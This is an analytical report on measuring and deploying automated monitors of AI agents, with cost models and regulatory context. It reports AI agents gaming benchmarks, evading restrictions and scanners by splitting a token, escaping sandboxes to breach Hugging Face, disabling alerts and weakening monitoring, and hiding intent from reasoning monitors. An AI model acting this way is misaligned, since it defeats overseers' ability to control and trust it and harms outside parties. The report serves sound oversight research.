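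The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions were of kinds that auto mode allows without a check, so the monitor never judged them. On the actions it checked, the monitor did no better than chance, blocking 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the rest. Some of these errors may be disagreements about what an ambiguous request permits, and reasonable people could disagree about that too. Even so, the ratio of *d* to *f* was about 1 here, compared with about 200 in Anthropic's own figures. A company can't use either ratio without knowing how often its own users give ambiguous instructions.

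The question matters more as the monitor is used for other kinds of work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The safety figures it had published were for Claude Code, where many mistakes are easy to reverse and a command's effect is relatively easy to predict.

### Violations nobody knew to look for

Some monitors read transcripts after an agent has acted. Anthropic and OpenAI test these monitors by writing transcripts that contain harmful actions and counting how many are flagged. This way they know which transcripts should be flagged, but GovAI points out that the result is informative only if the staged attacks resemble what a misbehaving agent would do.

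OpenAI says its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported. GovAI considers this weak evidence because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents commit 100 violations, 20 obvious and 80 subtle, and employees report only the obvious ones. A monitor that caught those 20 and 8 of the subtle ones would catch 28% of the violations, but its detection rate would be 100% if measured only against employees' reports.

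GovAI therefore asks companies to publish more figures, including the share of agents' work they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of staged attacks that reach a human reviewer, and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. The last figure matters because a reviewer can mistakenly dismiss a real violation.

Better reporting would still leave out violations that nobody has imagined. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a public set of programming problems in which some agents copied the official solution from the project's stored history. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 such an action and asked whether it was suspicious, the model classified it as routine. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report explaining the cheat. A developer who didn't know about this cheat would not have tested for it, so the monitor's measured miss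 rate would have stayed the same however often agents used it.

Hodoscope, a tool for finding such cases, groups similar actions, compares how often different agents take them, and shows people the actions that are unusually common for one agent. Zhong and colleagues used it to discover that agents could copy answers in a second set of problems, Commit0. After the organisers fixed this, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. In three tests, reviewers who followed the tool's suggestions found the first confirmed violation after looking at about four actions or fewer, on average, which was 6 to 23 times less work than choosing actions at random.

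The method relies on a difference between agents, so it could overlook a violation that all of them commit equally often. It finds new problems rather than counting them, and it doesn't produce a detection rate. It is useful for monitoring because people can add what they find to the monitor's instructions. Doing so made some weaker AI judges modestly more accurate.

### More flags than people can read

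AI companies use agents on such a large scale that even a very low false-alarm rate produces more flags than staff can review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or only one or two in every thousand. Anthropic's agents must therefore produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and the monitors' false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.2%. Staff review only one flag in two thousand, so this monitoring leads people to read no more than about one transcript in a million.

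OpenAI's reports imply that the company escalates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding agents' runs. The rate could be this low because the agents rarely misbehave or because the monitor rarely detects misbehavior.

Hiring more reviewers also has limits. Srikumar and Nguyen compare the problem to computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in monitoring centres report burnout. Computing costs have been easier to reduce. Anthropic cut the added cost of one set of automated checks for harmful content in models' answers from 23% to about 1%. It did this by running a light check on everything and a thorough check only on what the light one flagged. Auto mode has a similar two-stage design. These designs reduce the work for people only if the second stage is accurate enough to discard false flags without also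 discarding real violations.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports problems with a model that can work on a task for hours or days. In one internal test, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's messaging system. It instead followed the task's public rules for participants, which were to post on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions that should have stopped it, whereas earlier models had given up.

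OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. This did little harm because the post contained a useful improvement and no secrets. If it had contained confidential data, the harm would have been impossible to undo.

A monitor's misses do more harm when an agent keeps trying. If a monitor blocks 83% of prohibited attempts and its errors are random, a single attempt gets through 17% of the time, but at least one of five attempts gets through 61% of the time. In a long task, an agent can also reach a prohibited result through steps that each look acceptable, and OpenAI's existing checks mostly judged one action at a time.

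After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It trained the model to keep following instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. It therefore has the context of a transcript but can still prevent the agent's next action.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, after several weeks, reported no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

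This is encouraging, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases, a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. It admits that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. The severity ratings also deserve some scepticism, because a monitor that misses a failed action could also miss a similar one that succeeds. One "low-severity" miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did nothing only because it timed out. In another, the model tried without a good reason to get into other employees' machines and failed.

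OpenAI retrained the model and added the monitor at about the same time, so no one can tell from the quiet weeks afterwards which of the two helped. The record is good evidence that limited use under observation can reveal problems that earlier tests missed, but weaker evidence about the new monitor's accuracy.

### The Hugging Face incident

On the day it published that account, OpenAI was learning that other agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. These agents were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they were looking for the test's answers, and the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July.

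OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover the test, but other tools that monitor the company's computers and networks for unusual activity produced alerts. The table lists the three main alerts.

| Alert | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in the test were scanning the internal network and using a shared software service to exchange messages | Let the test continue |
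| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the same service | Took it offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Agents had gained further control over OpenAI's research systems | Stopped the test, and by the next day had found the connection to Hugging Face |

The first alert, two weeks before the intrusion, was correct, and the people who received it traced it to the right test. In GovAI's terms, the violation got as far as human review, but the reviewers didn't escalate it. In late May, an internal team had also noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the messages' significance even after the second alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings,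 and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The second alert led to a firm response, but the agents had regained internet access by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. Staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew about but had not removed the agents' reason to look for others.

No OpenAI monitor detected the intrusion into Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI. Staff linked this activity to the intrusion on 20 July, a full week after the intrusion ended, when they found stolen passwords and other credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

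A detection rate would be a poor summary of this incident because it would depend on what counts as a detection. OpenAI's monitoring produced at least three alerts about the agents' behaviour, but it did not catch the most harmful part in time to stop it.

### Would monitoring the agents' reasoning have prevented it?

OpenAI has since said that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. It also tested the automated reviewer from its programming product on records of the incident. In these early tests, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it examined.

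These claims are plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the program grading the test. But OpenAI chose what to test after it knew what had happened, and it doesn't report how many harmless runs the same monitors would have flagged. False alarms are a particular problem here because the agents' assigned task was to attack computer systems. OpenAI also notes that its standard filters against hacking would have flagged the agents' work on the test, but they would presumably have flagged legitimate attempts too, which is why OpenAI had switched them off.

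An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they did not. A new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. If the staff who receive a severe alert can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the test could continue unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. The intrusion lasted two days, so an hour's delay would still have left time to prevent most of it.

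The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive, because any alert that staff can't quickly explain now stops somebody's work. People whose work keeps getting stopped may press for fewer alerts or find quick explanations for them, much as the nurses' supervisors found reasons to excuse absences.

OpenAI didn't rely on monitoring alone for its most capable models. In August, it said that a significant number of research tasks remained paused until it could move them to more secure environments. Pausing a task prevents any harm it might cause, regardless of the monitor's accuracy, but also gives up the benefit of the work.

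### When reasoning becomes harder to monitor

A monitor can become less effective when the model it watches changes. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a substantial fall in what it calls monitorability, according to documentation quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how much a model's written reasoning reveals about its misbehaviour. A monitor that relies on this reasoning is likely to miss a violation that the reasoning doesn't mention.

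According to passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the fall also appeared in standard tests, in which OpenAI did not try to make the model evade monitoring. The more worrying finding, that models of this class could evade the reasoning monitors, comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

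In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall to break security and safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face incident. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on both the number of violations and the share the monitor catches. If an older model commits 100 violations and the monitor catches 80% of them, 20 go undetected. If a newer model commits 60 and the monitor catches 60%, 24 go undetected, which means more undetected harm if the violations are equally serious. OpenAI's published statements don't give the figures needed to make this comparison for real use.

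Astra also weakens the argument that current monitors would have prevented the July incident. The agents in that incident were unusually explicit in their reasoning, and a monitor that would have caught them might not catch a model that writes less about what it is doing. Auto mode's check is less exposed to this problem because it never reads the agent's reasoning, but it can't detect a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless. The two kinds of monitor can therefore cover some of each other's gaps.

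### What would have happened without a monitor?

Almost none of these cases has an unmonitored group to compare with. When a monitor blocks a command before it runs, however, the record of that command gives at least a partial view of what would have happened without the monitor. Anthropic describes two commands that would have run if the monitor had not blocked them. In one case, an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website. In the other, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing information tried to obtain full administrative control.

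It is less clear how much harm the monitoring prevented. Perhaps nobody would have read the report before an employee removed it. The engineers might also have supervised their agents more closely, or given them fewer permissions, if they had known no monitor was running. Companies also choose which successes to publish, and their misses become public mainly when they affect someone outside the company.

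Anthropic may already have the data for a better comparison with no monitoring. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, but Anthropic's published analysis of serious harm in real sessions covers only manual approval and auto mode. Sessions without checks would be the closest available baseline, though an imperfect one, because people who switch off the checks may do different work, sometimes in sealed environments where mistakes matter less. Among Anthropic's published results, the clearest comparison with no monitor is the commissioned test of hidden instructions, in which OpenAI's automated reviewer cut successful attacks from 19% to 6%.

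OpenAI's monitoring did some good in the Hugging Face incident. The alert of 19 July led staff to stop agents that were still extending their control over OpenAI's systems. Staff also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By then Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI service in its own records and might soon have traced the attack without help. The alert prevented the harm that the agents would have done in the meantime, which nobody can now measure.

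Repeated replays would give a more reliable estimate of a monitor's benefit. OpenAI's July test did part of this by recreating situations in which its model had misbehaved, though the model didn't always attempt the same thing again. Running each situation many times in a sealed copy, with the monitor on in half of the runs, would separate the monitor's effect from this variation and from any change in the model.

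## When should an automated monitor of AI systems be deployed?

A company with estimates of a monitor's error rates may be deciding whether to add the monitor to an activity that will go ahead anyway, or whether the monitor makes it acceptable to start an activity that would otherwise not go ahead. The same monitor can be well worth adding in the first case but not nearly good enough in the second.

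### Two decisions

In the payments example with ten $10,000 frauds, the monitor's net benefit was about $75,000 per 10,000 payments. If the agent will pay the invoices with or without the monitor, the company should add it.

If the company has not yet adopted the agent, it has to compare the monitored agent with its human clerks. The monitor misses two frauds, which cost $20,000, and its false alarms cost another $5,000. The total is $25,000, or $2.50 per payment. If the agent saves $1 per payment in wages, or $10,000, adopting it leaves the company $15,000 worse off if its clerks let no fraud through, and $5,000 worse off if they let one through. If the agent saves $3 per payment, adopting it is worthwhile in both cases.

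A company can ask what it would do if the monitor broke, to tell whether it is adding a monitor to a system it would run anyway or running a system only because it has a monitor. Many Claude Code users had already switched off all permission checks, and their agents would have kept running without a monitor. OpenAI faced the second decision with its long-running model, and restored access only after retraining the model and adding a monitor.

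### When a monitor leads to more activity

A company with a monitor also faces the second decision gradually, as it lets its agents do more. If the monitor prevents a share *m* of the harm per action, each action does 1 − *m* times as much harm as before. Total harm returns to its old level once the number of actions has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − *m*).

| Harm averted per action | Growth in actions that cancels the benefit |
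|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

These figures assume that the new actions are as risky as the old ones. If the company also gives its agents wider permissions, and the average action can do twice as much harm, the 80% monitor no longer reduces total harm once the agents take 2.5 times as many actions.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard is in place. OpenAI has done this, though as deliberate policy rather than through carelessness. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume under tighter security, and it extended its monitoring. On 20 September, after training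 had resumed, a model found a gap in the network controls and reached the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

It's hard to say whether the monitors reduced harm here, because that depends on what OpenAI would have done without them. If it would have continued training, the monitors ended an escape that might have gone on for days. If it would have kept training paused, the escape would not have happened. We also can't tell from this case or the long-running model how much of the activity happened because of the monitor, since OpenAI made other changes at the same time.

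There is also evidence that companies expand their use of AI agents without waiting for monitors. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the share of agents' tools that can take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. They argue that monitoring lagged well behind. Where that is true, refusing to install a monitor won't slow that expansion.

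Deploying a monitor may be justified even if total harm rises, because the extra work the AI systems do may be worth more than the harm. This justification is weaker when the company benefits and other people are harmed. A company can guard against unplanned growth by limiting the number of AI actions when it installs the monitor. For example, if it wants a monitor that prevents 80% of harm to halve total harm, it can allow at most 2.5 times as many actions as before.

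### Conditions to check first

Both decisions depend on estimates, and the monitor's real benefit can be much smaller than estimated. A company can check for the most likely causes of this gap in advance.

Whoever deploys a monitor should measure its error rates on cases like those it will handle. The miss rate of Anthropic's monitor ranged from under 6% to 81% between tests, so a rate measured on someone else's cases is a poor guide. The test cases should also be as long as the real tasks, because a test made up of single commands would not reveal that a monitor misses actions spread over several steps. In one incident, OpenAI's long-running model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner blocked it for using an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

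Staged cases also leave out whatever their designers did not think of, so the company needs to look for misses in real work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that, in most of its monitoring, OpenAI takes a random 5% of the activity its first detectors did not flag and sends it to a stronger reviewer. Finding misses this way can take a long time when violations are rare. If 10 of 100,000 unflagged transcripts contain a violation, a 5% sample has only a 40% chance of including at least one of them.

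A flag should lead to an action that the company can undo, because a false alarm then does little harm. Robodebt's automatic debts did not meet this condition. A pause usually does, but an agent stopped halfway through moving a database could leave the data unusable. The company can trigger a false alarm during a harmless task and time how long it takes to stop the agent and restart it. OpenAI has a central control that stops a research task's output within 35 seconds of the order. Its most urgent alerts usually arrive within 15 minutes, so speeding up the alerts would prevent more harm than speeding up the control.

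Someone also has to be free to read the flags. OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from paging staff at all hours about everything it monitors. Only alerts from its most advanced training runs can page staff at night. Most others wait for office hours, and paging is off for employees' use of Codex, its programming agent. A company can estimate the workload by multiplying the expected number of flags by the minutes each takes to review, then stage a violation at night to see who responds. Reviewers also need relevant knowledge. As Srikumar and Nguyen point out, a bank's reviewer has to tell a defensible judgement about a customer from a discriminatory one.

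The agent must not be able to alter the record or the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing ordinary coding work had weakened its internal monitoring and turned off alerts (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). Storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones protects the transcript, but not the settings that determine who gets an alert. The company can test both by giving a staff member exactly the agent's permissions and asking them to try to delete a log entry, remove a name from the alert list and start an unmonitored task.

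A monitor's errors should be independent of those of the AI agent it monitors. A company can test for this by forging one document and counting how many of its checks miss the forgery. If all of them miss it, together they protect no better than a single check would.

Independence of interest is harder to test, because AI companies run most of the monitors on their own agents. They have reasons to want an accurate monitor, but also to want one that rarely raises alarms. Outside assessors can help if the company can't suppress what they find. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the terms for one, Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't request a removal merely because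 a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Thezvi considers this a real advance that still falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Finally, the company should repeat its tests whenever the monitored model or the monitor changes. Detection rates measured on earlier models may be too high for GPT-6 Astra because its reasoning reveals less. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors built on two other GPT-5.6 models, partly because it had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol. Running the same staged tasks on the old and new versions shows whether more violations go undetected.

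These conditions matter more for the second decision. If an activity is already running, a company can switch on a flawed monitor now and fix its gaps later, as long as false alarms do little damage. But if the company starts the activity because it has a monitor, any harm the monitor misses would not otherwise have occurred.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, and Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the people responsible for oversight should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it when necessary, and safely halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

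Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists their duties, which include assigning competent people to oversight, monitoring the system's operation and keeping logs for at least six months. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, deployers must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use if they have reason to think normal use presents a risk.

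The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

An automated monitor can help a deployer carry out these duties, but it can't replace the human overseer. Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate, so a deployer could have a monitor, a log and a responsible employee and still detect very little. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. It recommends documenting who reviews the system, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happens next. These records describe the procedure but don't show how often it works.

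The Act also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers for reducing this bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since some people in the experiments on unreliable alarms did worse with an aid than without one, even though they knew the aid made mistakes.

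### What OpenAI requires of itself

Since August 2026, OpenAI's own rules have required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. For Astra, the rule covers every use of tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

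In September, OpenAI published guidelines for building safety cases for this stage of training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case suits the second decision because the developer has to justify the whole activity rather than show that a safeguard helps.

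According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, running a live monitor that catches as many violations as possible, and pausing a training run automatically after a serious alert. OpenAI's guidelines don't cover a model's use after training. OpenAI also calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new capabilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

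According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI said in October that it planned to tighten its rules by requiring a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work and automatically terminating any work that fell short. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also describes training the most advanced models without live internet access as the responsible approach for now.

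In the newest document, a proposal for the whole industry, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests criteria that focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. OpenAI would set the limits partly by how well a model predicts text. It has published these scores for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

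### The dispute over false assurance

OpenAI favours monitoring as one layer of protection among several. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company's view that all developers should monitor their most capable models. Srikumar and Nguyen give the best reason for this position. Limiting what agents can do, which some people prefer to monitoring, works only against failures that somebody has predicted, whereas a monitor may catch others. They would monitor some agents more than others. An agent that checks loan applications needs more monitoring than one that summarises meetings, and reviewers who spend their day on the second have less time for the first.

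Critics worry that a weak monitor makes people feel safer than they are. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one speaker complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI system once somebody is watching it. The same could happen with an automated monitor.

*OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi's response to OpenAI's account of its long-running model, makes the criticism in more detail. Thezvi accepts monitoring as one layer of defense but rejects it as a medium- or long-term answer to models that try to get around their restrictions, because those models will also get better at doing so. If a developer fixes each failure the monitor finds but not the tendency behind it, the remaining failures will increasingly be ones the monitor can't detect. OpenAI did go further than fixing individual failures when it retrained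 the model.

A monitor that gives false assurance can be worse than none, depending largely on how people act on that assurance. Suppose a company believes that its monitor averts 90% of harm when it really averts 60%. If the company changes nothing else, harm still falls by 60%. But if it runs four times as many actions because it expects total harm to fall to 40% of the old level, harm instead rises to 160% of that level. The overestimate could also do damage by leading staff to drop other checks, even if the number of actions stays the same.

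A monitor's records can make this problem worse if they count only completed violations, because they can hide a rise in attempts. Suppose agents attempt 100 violations in one month and the monitor blocks 80, and a few months later they attempt 300 and it blocks 285. Completed violations have fallen from 20 to 15, but the agents are trying three times as often. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on the blog thezvi, proposes that OpenAI count an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would make the increase visible and would take very little effort.

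### Harms too large to leave to a monitor

Some critics say certain activities should not go ahead. The same post quotes Sean Heelan, who argues that OpenAI should be allowed to run reinforcement learning only if it can guarantee that its models won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. If that guarantee is hard to give, he considers that the laboratory's problem. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone further and asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until there are safeguards approved by a third party.

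The blogger would accept some damage if it stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay, but sees possibly unlimited damage differently. Ability to pay matters because it limits how much of the damage a company bears. Suppose a project is worth $10 million a year to a company and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. A monitor that averts 80% of the risk reduces the chance to 1 in 5,000. Society's average annual loss falls from $100 million to $20 million, which is still twice what the project is worth. But if the company is worth only $1 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own average annual loss is $200,000 and the project looks very profitable to it.

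Adding a monitor still makes sense when a dangerous activity will continue regardless, as the monitor in the example saves society $80 million a year. But the monitor's net benefit is no reason to start the activity. The estimates are also least reliable for such disasters, because nobody can measure a detection rate on events that have never happened.

OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a system whose capabilities could lead to severe harm to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. For the most dangerous capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed what users had authorised, although it could have released the model with more monitoring.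 However, OpenAI decides for itself what counts as sufficient, and Heelan objects to a company making that judgement about risks to other people.

### A worked decision: checking new bank customers

Srikumar and Nguyen mention a bank that uses AI agents to verify new clients' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. The invented figures below show how such a bank could decide whether to deploy a monitor.

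The bank gets 1,000 applications a day. Its clerks cost $10 per application and wrongly accept one fraudulent customer every five days, at a loss of $10,000 each time. An AI agent would cost $0.50 per application but would wrongly accept two such customers a day. A monitor with *d* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.02 would hold suspicious applications until a person reviewed them. Each review costs $15, each wrongful delay costs a further $5, and running the monitor adds 20% to the agent's computing cost. For simplicity, this example assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes.

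| Cost per day | Clerks | Agent alone | Agent with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | $10,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Fraud losses | $2,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Monitor, reviews and delays | $0 | $0 | about $520 |
| Total | $12,000 | $20,500 | about $6,020 |

If the bank is going to use the agent anyway, the monitor saves about $14,500 a day. With the same false-alarm rate, it would be worth having even if it caught only 3% of the frauds.

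The bank would not use the agent alone, though, because its clerks are cheaper. It would adopt the agent only with a monitor that catches at least 45% of the frauds. With a monitor that catches 75%, the bank's costs fall by half, but fraud losses rise from $2,000 to $5,000 a day. If people whose identities were stolen bear some of those losses, the bank should count their losses as well as its own before it calls this an improvement.

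The workload is manageable, with about 21 flags a day taking five and a half hours to review. If the monitor did as badly as auto mode did on ambiguous requests, where *d* was 19% and *f* was 20%, reviewers would face about 200 flags a day, or 50 hours of work. The agent with the monitor would then cost about $300 a day more than the agent alone.

The bank should therefore test the monitor before it decides. It could give the agent 50 staged applications with forgeries like those its fraud team has seen, choosing ones the agent is likely to accept wrongly, and count how many the monitor holds. If the monitor catches 38 of them, its true detection rate is probably between 63% and 86%, safely above 45%, as long as real fraudsters use similar methods. The bank should also run the monitor on ordinary past applications and compare false-alarm rates across groups of customers, because a low average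 could hide a high rate for people with foreign documents.

If the results hold up, the bank could start with 100 applications a day and leave the rest to its clerks. The monitor should check identities against a source that the applicant didn't supply, and the agent should have no access to the monitor's logs or settings. If the agent assesses people's credit, the bank should also plan for the AI Act's oversight duties.

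The bank should set the maximum number of applications in advance. The monitor prevents 75% of the fraud per application, so at 4,000 applications a day total losses would reach $20,000, as much as the agent alone would have caused at 1,000. Losses would exceed the clerks' $2,000 at just over 400 applications a day. If the agent's developer replaces the underlying model, the clerks should take the applications back until the monitor has passed the staged test again.
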